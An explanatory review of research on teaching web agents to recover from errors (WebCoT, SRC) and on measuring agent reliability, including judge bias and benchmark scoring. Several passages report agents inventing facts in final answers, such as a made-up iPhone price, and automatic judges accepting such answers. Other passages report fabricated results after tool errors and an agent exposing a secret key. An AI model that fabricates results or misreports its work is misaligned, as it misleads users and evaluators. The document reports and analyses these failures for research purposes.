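Hu and colleagues started by having Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, attempt the training tasks and judge its own attempts. They kept only the attempts it judged successful, a method called rejection sampling. This shows the model which of its attempts worked but leaves its reasoning unchanged.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise

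$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid q, c_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, c_t, h_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $c_t$ is the shortened history, $h_t$ is the thought at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training trajectories. The score goes up when the model assigns a higher probability to the written thought and the action that follows it. Rewriting the thoughts therefore changes what the model learns, even if every action stays the same.

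### Reflection and lookahead: cutting out the detour

The examples of reflection and lookahead come from attempts in which the agent went in a circle:

1. The software looks for a page that appears twice in a trajectory.
2. It deletes the steps between the two appearances.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a new thought for each remaining step. It sees the task, the earlier steps, the current page, the action the agent took and everything that happened afterwards.
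4. The new thoughts replace the originals.

The prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to write as if the action had not yet happened, explain what the action will contribute, and plan the next steps.

Suppose the agent ticks "free breakfast" in the hotel task, notices the mistake, unticks it and then ticks "free cancellation". The unfiltered list appears twice, so the software removes the two wasted clicks. The new thought before the correct click might be: "The user needs a refundable room. Filtering by free cancellation should leave only suitable hotels, and then I can sort them by price."

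The finished example no longer contains the mistake, so it teaches the agent to take a direct route and plan ahead, but not to notice that something has gone wrong. This makes "reflection" a slightly misleading name. The method also misses errors that don't produce a loop. For example, an agent that ticks the wrong box and carries on until it places the hold may never see the same page twice.

### Branching: one passage instead of many calls

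For branching, Hu and colleagues ran WebDreamer, using GPT-4o to predict the result of each candidate action and score it. They kept the successful attempts and put each comparison into a fixed template. It lists every candidate with a thought, a predicted result and a score, then gives the chosen action. An entry for the hotel task might read:

> Ticking "free breakfast" would leave hotels that include breakfast, which the user didn't ask for. Score: 0. Ticking "free cancellation" would leave hotels with refundable rooms. Score: 0.5. I will tick "free cancellation".

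After training, Llama writes all of this itself in a single call. Under the agent's instructions, it should compare up to three actions when it is uncertain and may skip the comparison on simple steps. This saves a lot of computation, but Llama now both proposes and judges the actions, so one misreading of the page can affect the whole comparison.

### Rollback: making a mistake on purpose

Successful trajectories contain few mistakes to learn from, so Hu and colleagues created some:

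1. They took a successful trajectory and picked steps from it at random.
2. At each of these steps, a model proposed a different action from the one that had worked.
3. The software carried out that action in a real browser and checked that it led to a different page.
4. If the new route failed, they labelled "go back" as the correct next action.
5. A model then compared the two pages and wrote a short reason for going back.

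In the hotel task, the software could take the trajectory up to step 5, tick "free breakfast" instead, and add the thought "This filter doesn't ensure free cancellation, so I should return to the previous page."

Hu and colleagues don't explain how far the software follows the wrong route or how it decides that the route has failed. Their formula adds up the score over every step in a trajectory, including the deliberate mistake, so taken literally, it trains the model to make the mistake as well as to recover from it. Developers can avoid this by leaving the wrong action out of the calculation, but Hu and colleagues don't mention doing so. In their notation, the wrong action also follows the original thought, which argued for the right action. That may be a slip, since they generated a new thought for each wrong action.

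Hu and colleagues suggest that rollback is particularly useful where irreversible errors matter, but their agent learns only to go back one page at a time, which can't undo such errors. Creating the training examples is also risky, because a deliberately wrong action on a live site could place a real hold. None of the mistakes in the examples comes from a page written to deceive the agent, so they don't directly teach it to resist prompt injection.

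### Cumulative training

Not every task needs elaborate reasoning. If the agent can already complete a task by exploring in the usual way, Hu and colleagues see no reason to teach it a more complicated method. They therefore start with the rejection-sampling examples and add the others in stages, which they call cumulative training:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D^c_L &= D_{\text{rej}} \cup \{(q,\tau) \in D_L : q \notin Q_{\text{rej}}\} \\
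D^c_B &= D^c_L \cup \{(q,\tau) \in D_B : q \notin Q^c_L\} \\
D^c_R &= D^c_B \cup \{(q,\tau) \in D_R : q \notin Q^c_B\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The set $D_{\text{rej}}$ contains the rejection-sampling examples, and $D_L$, $D_B$ and $D_R$ contain the examples of reflection with lookahead, branching and rollback, respectively. Each example pairs a query $q$ with a trajectory $\tau$. $Q$ with a training set's label is the set of queries that training set already covers, and the superscript $c$ marks a cumulative set. A branching example, for instance, is added only if the training set doesn't already cover its query.

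This works for branching, but it seems to exclude every rollback example. Rollback examples are built from trajectories that succeeded through plain exploration, reflection or branching, so their queries are already covered. For example, if plain exploration solves the hotel task, the software can build a rollback example from that trajectory, but the third line rejects the example because the hotel query is already in the set. The final training set $D^c_R$ would therefore be identical to $D^c_B$.

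That probably didn't happen, because the model trained on the final set performed noticeably better. Hu and colleagues may have added the rollback examples without applying the exclusion, but they don't say so.

The rule for reflection has a similar problem. If an attempt contained a loop but eventually succeeded, its query is already among the rejection-sampling examples. Hu and colleagues describe this stage differently in a later experiment, where they rewrite the reasoning in trajectories with loops and leave the others unchanged. This replaces examples instead of adding new queries.

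Hu and colleagues' November 2025 conference version keeps the preprint's rules. Anyone who wants to reproduce the training set would need to check the code, which is listed in Tencent AI Lab's *Self-Improving Agent* repository alongside two related projects.

### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

Hu and colleagues tested the agent on WebVoyager, Mind2Web-Live and the question-answering test SimpleQA. They compared WebCoT with untrained models and with distillation, in which they fine-tuned Llama on successful trajectories from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

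| Model | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 24.68% | 5.7% | 25% |
| Llama, rejection sampling | 29.50% | 7.5% | 33% |
| Llama, distillation from QwQ-32B | 30.65% | 18.9% | 52% |
| Llama, reflection and lookahead | 31.77% | 17.0% | 49% |
| Llama, with branching added | 34.38% | 15.1% | 52% |
| Llama, with rollback added (full WebCoT) | 41.04% | 20.8% | 56% |
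| QwQ-32B, untrained | 31.69% | 15.1% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 34.54% | 18.8% | 61% |

The full method raised Llama's score on all three benchmarks. It beat GPT-4o on WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live, but not on SimpleQA. Its lead over QwQ distillation was more than ten points on WebVoyager, but only about two on Mind2Web-Live and four on SimpleQA.

Mind2Web-Live is too small to reliably separate methods with similar scores. The scores are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the drop from 17.0% to 15.1% after adding branching is one task, as is WebCoT's lead over QwQ distillation. The improvement over untrained Llama, from three tasks to 11, is more convincing.

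Rejection sampling is a better baseline than untrained Llama for measuring the effect of rewritten reasoning, because it also involves training on successful attempts. Compared with rejection sampling, training on the reflection set raised scores by only 2.3 points on WebVoyager but by 16 on SimpleQA. Training on the rollback set produced the largest gain on WebVoyager, 6.7 points. It also used the least new text, less than 1% of the tokens that GPT-4o-mini generated for the training data.

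One possible explanation is that only the rollback examples show a mistake followed by a correction, a pattern Tsui found to be rare in ordinary training data. But Hu and colleagues never trained a model on rollback examples without the other two kinds, so the extra 6.7 points may depend on what the model had already learned.

The effect also varied between sites. Adding rollback raised success from 40.5% to 59.5% on the course site Coursera and from 32.5% to 46.3% on Google Maps. It made no difference on BBC News. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, success fell from 34.9% to 27.9%, slightly below untrained Llama's score.

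GPT-4o judged whether the agent had completed each task. Its instructions were to go by the page if the agent's answer contradicted it, but to accept anything in the answer that the page didn't mention. An agent could therefore pass by making up a plausible price that the page didn't show.

Hu and colleagues also describe the test set inconsistently. They report 428 WebVoyager tasks, but the average scores fit a total of about 385. They list the sports site ESPN among the excluded websites but report results for it.

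Hu and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. WebCoT scored 25.52% on WebVoyager, compared with 22.08% for rejection sampling and 22.59% for training on GPT-4o's successful trajectories. Its advantage over rejection sampling was 3.4 points, down from 11.5 with Llama. On the other two benchmarks, the advantage was one or two points. The table seems to have the headings for these benchmarks swapped, since the scores under SimpleQA fit the 53 tasks of Mind2Web-Live. The method seems to help Qwen too, but much less than it helped Llama.

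### Does the rewritten reasoning matter?

The training examples differ from ordinary attempts in both their actions and their reasoning. To separate their effects, Hu and colleagues trained more versions of Llama on the same trajectories but with the agent's original reasoning.

| Training set | Reasoning | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection and lookahead | Rewritten | 31.77% | 17.0% | 49% |
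| Reflection and lookahead | Original | 31.43% | 11.3% | 47% |
| With branching added | Rewritten | 34.38% | 15.1% | 52% |
| With branching added | Original | 28.01% | 20.8% | 48% |

Rewriting the reasoning in the reflection set made almost no difference to results on WebVoyager. Most of the set's small gain over rejection sampling seems to come from the improved trajectories, probably because they no longer contain loops.

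The reasoning mattered much more for branching. Adding WebDreamer's successful trajectories with their original reasoning lowered the WebVoyager score from 31.43% to 28.01%, while adding them with the written comparison raised it from 31.77% to 34.38%. This makes sense because WebDreamer chose its actions by comparing predictions, and without the comparison, the trajectories show which action was chosen but not why.

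The Mind2Web-Live results don't fit this explanation. The branching set with original reasoning did better there than the rewritten version and matched the full WebCoT. The difference is only three tasks, but Hu and colleagues don't mention it when they discuss the experiment.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect of training with a request to find a musician in the BBC's music news. The page had no "Music" link. The agent trained by rejection sampling clicked "Travel", while the WebCoT agent reasoned that music might come under "Culture" and clicked that. They chose this example to show their method at its best.

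### When lookahead becomes invention

Rewriting reasoning may help on attempts with loops, but Hu and colleagues got worse results when they extended it to the rest by adding lookahead to every rejection-sampling trajectory. Success fell from 31.77% to 19.22% on WebVoyager, well below untrained Llama, and from 17.0% to 9.4% on Mind2Web-Live. It stayed at 49% on SimpleQA.

The resulting agent often made things up. On an Apple page, it reported a price of $799 for a 128 GB iPhone, although the page didn't mention that model or its price. On the calculation site Wolfram Alpha, it claimed that it had already entered the question, and it tried to click element 11 on a page with only five numbered elements.

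Hu and colleagues take this as support for using complex reasoning only where the agent needs it. The way they created the examples may also be to blame. GPT-4o-mini had access to later pages, so the thoughts it wrote could include information the agent didn't yet have. A model trained on many such thoughts might learn to state facts before finding them. In the hotel task, it could name the cheapest refundable room before opening the list. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both published errors.

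The experiment compares rewriting all trajectories with rewriting only those that contain loops, so it also doesn't test the whole cumulative rule. A direct test would compare WebCoT with a model trained on all its branching and rollback examples, including those for tasks that plain exploration had already solved.

### Fewer tokens, but not clearly fewer steps

Putting the comparison into the model's own reasoning greatly reduces the number of tokens generated. On WebVoyager, WebCoT generated an average of 422 tokens per query (median 332), compared with 2,666 (median 1,580) for WebDreamer.

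These figures suggest that WebCoT doesn't often write out a full comparison. If a task takes ten steps, 422 tokens is only about 42 per step, hardly enough for three predictions with reasons and scores. The agent may compare actions only when it is uncertain, as its instructions suggest. Hu and colleagues don't report WebDreamer's success rate on these tasks, so the experiment shows clear savings but not whether the trained model chooses as well as the procedure it imitates.

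Hu and colleagues also claim that training on rollback examples makes trajectories shorter. They took 97 tasks that the agent solved both before and after they added rollback, removed those with the same number of steps, and were left with 59. For each of these, they calculated

$$\Delta L_i = |\tau^B_i| - |\tau^R_i|$$

where $|\tau^B_i|$ is the number of steps before adding rollback and $|\tau^R_i|$ is the number afterwards. If the agent took ten steps before and eight afterwards, the result is 2. A positive number therefore means that the rollback version was faster.

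The accompanying text reverses the formula's meaning and says that a negative number means the rollback version took fewer steps. The average was −0.23 and the median −1, so according to the formula, the rollback version usually took slightly more steps. Both the preprint and the conference version contain this error. Hu and colleagues may have written the formula backwards and calculated the numbers correctly, or they may have misread the result.

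Either way, the average difference is small, about 0.14 steps when the 38 tasks with equal lengths are included. The comparison also leaves out tasks that the agent solved only after learning to roll back, and these may have needed extra steps. A longer trajectory isn't necessarily bad if the extra steps correct a mistake.

The success rates correspond to about 132 solved tasks without rollback and 158 with it. If the 97 shared successes come from the same test set, the rollback version solved 61 tasks that the earlier version had failed, but failed 35 that the earlier version had solved. Some of these changes may come from differences in the live websites between runs.

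### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

An agent's real mistakes may differ from the random wrong turns in WebCoT's rollback examples. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) introduces a method, SRC, that collects corrections while the agent makes its own mistakes. During training, a stronger model acts as its teacher:

1. The agent, called the student, takes up to three actions.
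2. A reviewer, which is the teacher with one set of instructions, looks at the screenshots and actions. It either accepts them or identifies the first harmful action.
3. If the reviewer finds a harmful action, the software resets the site and replays the steps that came before it.
4. A corrector, the teacher with different instructions, sees the restored page and the reason for the rollback. It supplies a better action.
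5. The software carries out this action and saves it as a training example. The student then continues.
6. At the end, a program checks whether the student completed the task.

In the hotel task, the student might tick "free breakfast", sort the list and open the first hotel. The reviewer would identify ticking that filter as the first harmful action, although the later steps seemed reasonable. After the reset, the corrector would tick "free cancellation".

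SRC uses rollback to find the right action, but the corrected trajectory used for training omits both the mistake and the rollback. The student learns what to do on pages it actually reaches, while WebCoT's agent learns to recognize a bad page and go back.

The reviewer also has instructions not to reject an action just because it would have taken a different route, and normally to accept an action when unsure whether it is harmful. To keep a variety of solutions, the software groups each task's successful trajectories by length, main type of action and number of corrections, and saves up to three from each group. The final WebArena-Infinity training set had 9,183 examples, of which only 14.2% were actions by the corrector and the rest were accepted actions by the student.

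The researchers tested SRC on WebArena-Lite, WebArena-Infinity (which uses generated websites with automatic checks), and a selection of desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The trained agents worked without a teacher during testing.

| Training | WebArena-Infinity | WebArena-Lite | OSWorld selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Expert demonstrations | 25.3% | 20.5% | 27.2% |
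| Corrections after a complete attempt | 31.8% | 26.8% | Not reported |
| Expert demonstrations and SRC | 35.0% | 24.0% | 40.2% |

SRC outperformed training on expert demonstrations alone in all three tests, but correcting complete attempts worked better than SRC on WebArena-Lite. On WebArena-Infinity, almost all of SRC's advantage over demonstrations came from harder tasks. Success on the hardest group rose from 11.5% to 22.3%, while success on the easiest group barely changed. The agent also took more steps, averaging 28.1 compared with 12.1 after training on demonstrations alone, which is further evidence that better recovery does not necessarily shorten trajectories.

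More frequent reviews didn't help. The next table shows the student's success rate with the teacher's help on 320 tasks in three applications, for different numbers of actions between reviews.

| Actions per review | Success with the teacher | Teacher queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 3,324 |
| 3 | 51.9% | 2,529 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 2,589 |
| 7 | 50.6% | 1,831 |

Reviewing every action used the most queries and had the lowest success rate. It may be hard to tell from a single action whether a detour will be useful, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Reviewing every three actions produced the most successes, but only four more than reviewing every seven, which needed 28% fewer queries.

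The number of teacher queries needed to collect SRC's training data is unclear. The main results list an average of 12.0 queries per task on WebArena-Infinity, less than half the 27.4 for correcting complete attempts. A more detailed table for the same collection lists 27.7 queries per completed task. If the higher number is the right one for this comparison, SRC does not reduce the number of queries as claimed.

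SRC also requires resetting a website and repeating the student's actions, which isn't possible on a live booking site. WebCoT needs only the back button, so it can collect examples on live sites.

The two methods haven't been compared directly, and their scores come from different models and mostly different tasks.

### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

WebCoT and SRC both train a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and learns from rewards for the outcome, so it could discover ways to recover that don't appear in any example.

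Hu and colleagues didn't compare WebCoT with reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning requires too many slow and expensive attempts on live websites, where an attempt may fail because the site has changed. They add that the reasoning it produces is hard to predict, whereas their examples specify what the model should learn.

These are good reasons to prefer written examples for a live booking site, where every failed attempt could leave a reservation behind, but they are less convincing as reasons not to compare WebCoT with reinforcement learning at all. Hu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for web agents often uses WebArena's resettable sites, so they could have compared both methods there. WebCoT beat rejection sampling and QwQ distillation in their experiments, but they didn't test whether it would beat reinforcement learning with a similar budget. SRC's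 experiments don't include such a comparison either.

There is some evidence that rewarding success isn't enough to teach recovery. The model Ye and colleagues tested benefited from rewinding only after they trained it specifically to rewind. But that training was also reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that written examples are necessary.

Hu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work. An agent could first learn from written examples to compare actions and go back, then learn through reinforcement learning when doing so is worth the extra steps. It would still need a site that researchers can reset, or rules that prevent irreversible actions while it learns.

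## What success rates show about reliability

WebCoT completed 41.04% of its WebVoyager tasks. That average doesn't show whether it would complete the same tasks again, whether it recovers after a mistake, or how much its failures would harm a user. For example, two booking agents could each succeed 90% of the time, but when they fail, one might only report that it couldn't make the booking, while the other might book the wrong room at a non-refundable rate.

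In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does). They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability as a separate quality for systems that act on the outside world.

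### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

An average of 80% over a whole benchmark is harder to interpret. If every task succeeds 80% of the time, pass^8 is 17%. If the agent always completes four fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest, pass^8 is 80%. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each task. With $n$ runs of each of $T$ tasks, and $c_x$ successes on task $x$, the estimate is

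$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x=1}^{T} \frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent holds the right hotel room in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so that task contributes 60% to pass^2.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to OSWorld, a benchmark of mostly short desktop tasks. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The next table gives their results for three runs. The last column shows what pass^3 would be if all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent.

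| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

All three agents were much more consistent than the figures in the last column, so their failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Even so, about one in eight of the tasks Claude solved in an average run were tasks it failed in at least one other run.

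Randomness in the model's choice of words only partly explains why results vary between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less consistent. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions, written with knowledge of how the benchmark would score the task, raised GPT-5's from 45.4% to 57.6%. A user who asks for the "cheapest" room without mentioning taxes might likewise get different rooms on different days, and rollback would not clarify which one the user meant.

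High consistency isn't always good. Rabanser and colleagues score it as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 whether the agent always completes a task or always fails it. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

### How certain are WebCoT's gains?

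Chance also affects comparisons between agents. Adding rollback examples raised WebCoT's WebVoyager score from 34.38% to 41.04%. If the two scores came from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference, which is its typical variation by chance, would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks in each sample. The next table uses two values of $n$, the 428 tasks that Hu and colleagues report and the roughly 385 that fit their scores.

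| Comparison on WebVoyager | Difference | Standard errors, 428 tasks | Standard errors, 385 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebCoT with and without rollback examples | 6.7 points | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| WebCoT and distillation from QwQ-32B | 10.4 points | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Researchers often treat a difference of about two standard errors as the minimum for statistical significance. The lead over QwQ distillation is well above this threshold. The gain from rollback is borderline, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 13.1 points with 428 tasks and just includes zero with 385.

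But the samples weren't independent, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which version is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the tasks where the results differ. If $b$ is the number that only the new version solved and $c$ the number that only the old version solved, it calculates

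$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For WebCoT, the estimated counts of 61 and 35 tasks differ by $26/\sqrt{96}$, or about 2.7 standard errors. The paired evidence for a gain is therefore stronger than the first calculation suggests, although the counts are reconstructions.

A paired test on single runs still can't show which tasks the agent has learned to solve. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of interface elements, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs with the same setup on 278 tasks, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 changed from success to failure, and about 24 from failure to success. WebCoT's two versions differed on about a quarter of their tasks, so many of those differences may also be due to chance.

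The test allows for chance changes, which tend to cancel out, but not for a site that worked better on the day of the second evaluation or a training run that happened to turn out well. Training each version several times and alternating the evaluation runs would address both problems.

### How the judge changes the score

A larger sample doesn't correct a judge's bias. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. An agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time would score 41%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would score 48%. The judge inflates both scores and shrinks the gap from ten points to seven. If the weaker agent then learns to write more convincing final answers, and the judge accepts 30% of its failures, that agent would also score 48% without completing any more tasks.

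Xue and colleagues found this kind of error when they compared automatic judges with human labels on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 live tasks. WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, agreed with the human labels on 73.9% of attempts. A major cause of disagreement was that agents invented facts in their final answers and the judge accepted them. WebCoT's evaluation followed WebVoyager's judging method.

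Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the final answer. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the screenshots that bear on them, and decides from those and the list of actions. With the reasoning model o4-mini, it agreed with people 85.7% of the time. But good average agreement doesn't guarantee accurate comparisons between agents:

| Judge | Operator | Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
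| People | 61.3% | 56.3% | 5.0 points |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 71.8% | 59.7% | 12.1 points |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 58.3% | 47.3% | 11.0 points |

Both versions of WebJudge rank the agents correctly but report more than twice the actual gap between them. That error is as large as WebCoT's gain from rollback examples.

The choice of judge can matter even more on other benchmarks. When Xue and colleagues applied WebJudge with o4-mini to the attempts that Lù and colleagues had collected, its precision was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier judge, partly because it was strict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts on WebArena, WebJudge with o4-mini counted 33.3% as successes, while people counted 55.1% and a GPT-4o judge that read the page's text counted 64.1%. The success rate under the benchmark's own rules was 30.8%.

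Judges that read every screenshot, or only the last one, also agreed less with people as attempts got longer. This particularly affects recovery methods because detours and returns make attempts longer. A judge that sees only the final page may also miss a reservation the agent made on a route it later abandoned.

Errors in the tasks themselves have a similar effect. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Compared with the full set, the agents were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks, and their confidence matched their results better.

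### Which websites count

Benchmarks that run on live websites change as the websites change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They keep their own benchmark usable by replacing broken tasks with ones of similar difficulty, but two agents tested a year apart will have attempted somewhat different tasks on somewhat different websites.

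When evaluating WebCoT, Hu and colleagues removed sites they couldn't reach because of regional restrictions or blocked addresses. These included Booking, Amazon and Google Flights from WebVoyager, and nearly 50 sites from Mind2Web-Live, among them Delta, United, Ryanair, Rentalcars and Tripadvisor. WebCoT's scores therefore provide little evidence about tasks like holding a hotel room, where comparing filters is useful and a wrong final click is costly.

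### Where current agents stand

Agents now do very well on the older OSWorld tasks, which take a person a median of about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system overall at 90.2%. Claude's standard deviation is listed as 0.0 only because its score comes from a single run.

Longer tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim with receipts from an inbox and a bank account. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The full-completion score counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the credit earned on each task.

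| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum effort | 39.25% | 69.56% | The same leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own test, with modified tasks and grading |

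The full-completion rate has roughly doubled in a few months, but the best agents still leave more than half of these tasks unfinished. In WebArena-Pro, the best agents completed 62.3% of browser tasks, which are mostly shorter.

Partial credit can hide this gap. A hotel booking that passes three of four checkpoints could have the right city, date and price but the wrong cancellation terms. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. Steel, which tracks published scores, identifies Astra's figure as partial credit on the benchmark's offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Partial credit and full completion can also move in opposite directions. When Claude Opus 5 used "xhigh" effort instead of "high", its partial score rose from 68.92% to 73.11%, but full completion fell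 from 36.89% to 33.33%.

The top of the ranking is uncertain too. The full-completion scores of Opus 5 and Muse Spark don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108. They match 43 of 97 for Opus 5 and 42 of 107 for Muse Spark, so the agents may not have been scored on the same tasks. If the 11 missing tasks counted as failures, Opus 5 would score 39.8%. Even as reported, its lead over Muse Spark is less than one standard error.

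Step limits can also change how agents rank. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, fully completed 13.9% of tasks with a limit of 500 steps. Snorkel AI lists it at 4.6% with a limit of 150 steps, apparently on the same test, since the partial scores match those in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% at both limits. It can take several actions in one step, so the 150-step limit restricts it much less. A tight limit can also hide the benefit of recovery, as it did for WebRollback.

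More steps don't solve the longest tasks, though. In the June tests, none of the models the benchmark's developers compared by task length fully completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. These models spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. The developers see this as a weakness, which seems plausible, but the figure doesn't show how many errors the models missed. An agent that makes few mistakes, or fixes them quickly, would also spend little of its activity on repair. Each model's figure also comes from a single run.

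### Measuring recovery directly

The most direct way to measure recovery is to cause an error and see what the agent does. For the hotel task, researchers could start one set of runs just after step 5 with the correct filter, and another at the same point with "free breakfast" ticked instead. If the agent succeeded in 85% of the first set and 60% of the second, the error would have lowered its success rate by 25 percentage points. Researchers could also record how often the agent noticed the wrong filter, how many steps it took to fix the error, and whether it left an unwanted reservation behind.

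Rabanser and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind. They made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, for instance by returning an authentication error, and divided the agent's accuracy with these faults by its normal accuracy. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1, which suggests that they handle technical failures well. However, a failed call is usually easier to notice than a wrong filter, which still produces an ordinary page of hotels.

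*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invented a result even after seeing an error message. When a tool silently returned incomplete data, they had no error message to reflect on. The paper also notes that WebArena, OSWorld and other common benchmarks don't control the type of fault, how long it lasts or whether another route exists, so their scores can't measure recovery separately.

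*WAREX* (2025) applies fault insertion to web agents by placing a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy can add delays, network errors, broken scripts and pop-ups to existing benchmarks, and it can also insert attacks. The added faults test recovery from problems on the site, whereas the hotel mistake is the agent's own.

Inserting an error doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the agent may never see the information it needs to notice the error. *SSCBench* (2026) warns that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in whether the agent saw that information. For example, one hotel page may print "non-refundable" beside the price, while another puts it behind a link. An agent that ignores the printed label has failed to use evidence, and reflection might help. If the agent never opens the link, it has failed to look for evidence, and a check before booking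 might help instead.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery should specify the faults and when they occurred. It describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who annotated 1,794 agent runs step by step. They marked where each failure began, how it developed and whether the agent had a chance to recover, none of which a final pass or fail result shows.

No published test appears to measure how often today's strongest models repair a wrong click deliberately introduced into a browser session. The closest figure is BacktrackAgent's estimated repair rate of about 12%, which comes from a smaller model and recorded mobile pages.

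### How bad a failure is

Severity needs its own measure because a rare failure can outweigh many harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules in each τ-bench run and rate the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Their safety score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The last term is the average severity of runs that broke a rule. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for an agent that books hotels.

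They leave this score out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a serious harm. But the score itself can still hide one, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of runs scores 0.975, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation in 2.5% of runs. A user would want to see frequency and severity separately, and to know which harms rollback could repair. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include frequency, severity, recovery success and the time taken to return to safety.

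A successful action can also do harm. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a code repository as instructed but exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't help if someone had already copied the key.

### Do recovery methods help the strongest models?

No published experiment appears to compare how today's strongest models browse with and without reflection, branching or rollback. For reflection, the closest evidence comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. They ran each task several times, had a model extract a plan from the successes and failures, and gave that plan to the agent for its next runs. They repeated this process once. All runs used the clarified instructions.

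| Model | Success in all three runs, no plan | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 and Kimi became more consistent, while Claude got worse and then mostly returned to its starting level. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked through code, making changes that the feedback model couldn't see on the screen. The experiment tests learning between attempts rather than recovery during one, and the feedback model was told which attempts had succeeded. A web agent making a booking would have no practice runs and no information about which attempts succeeded.

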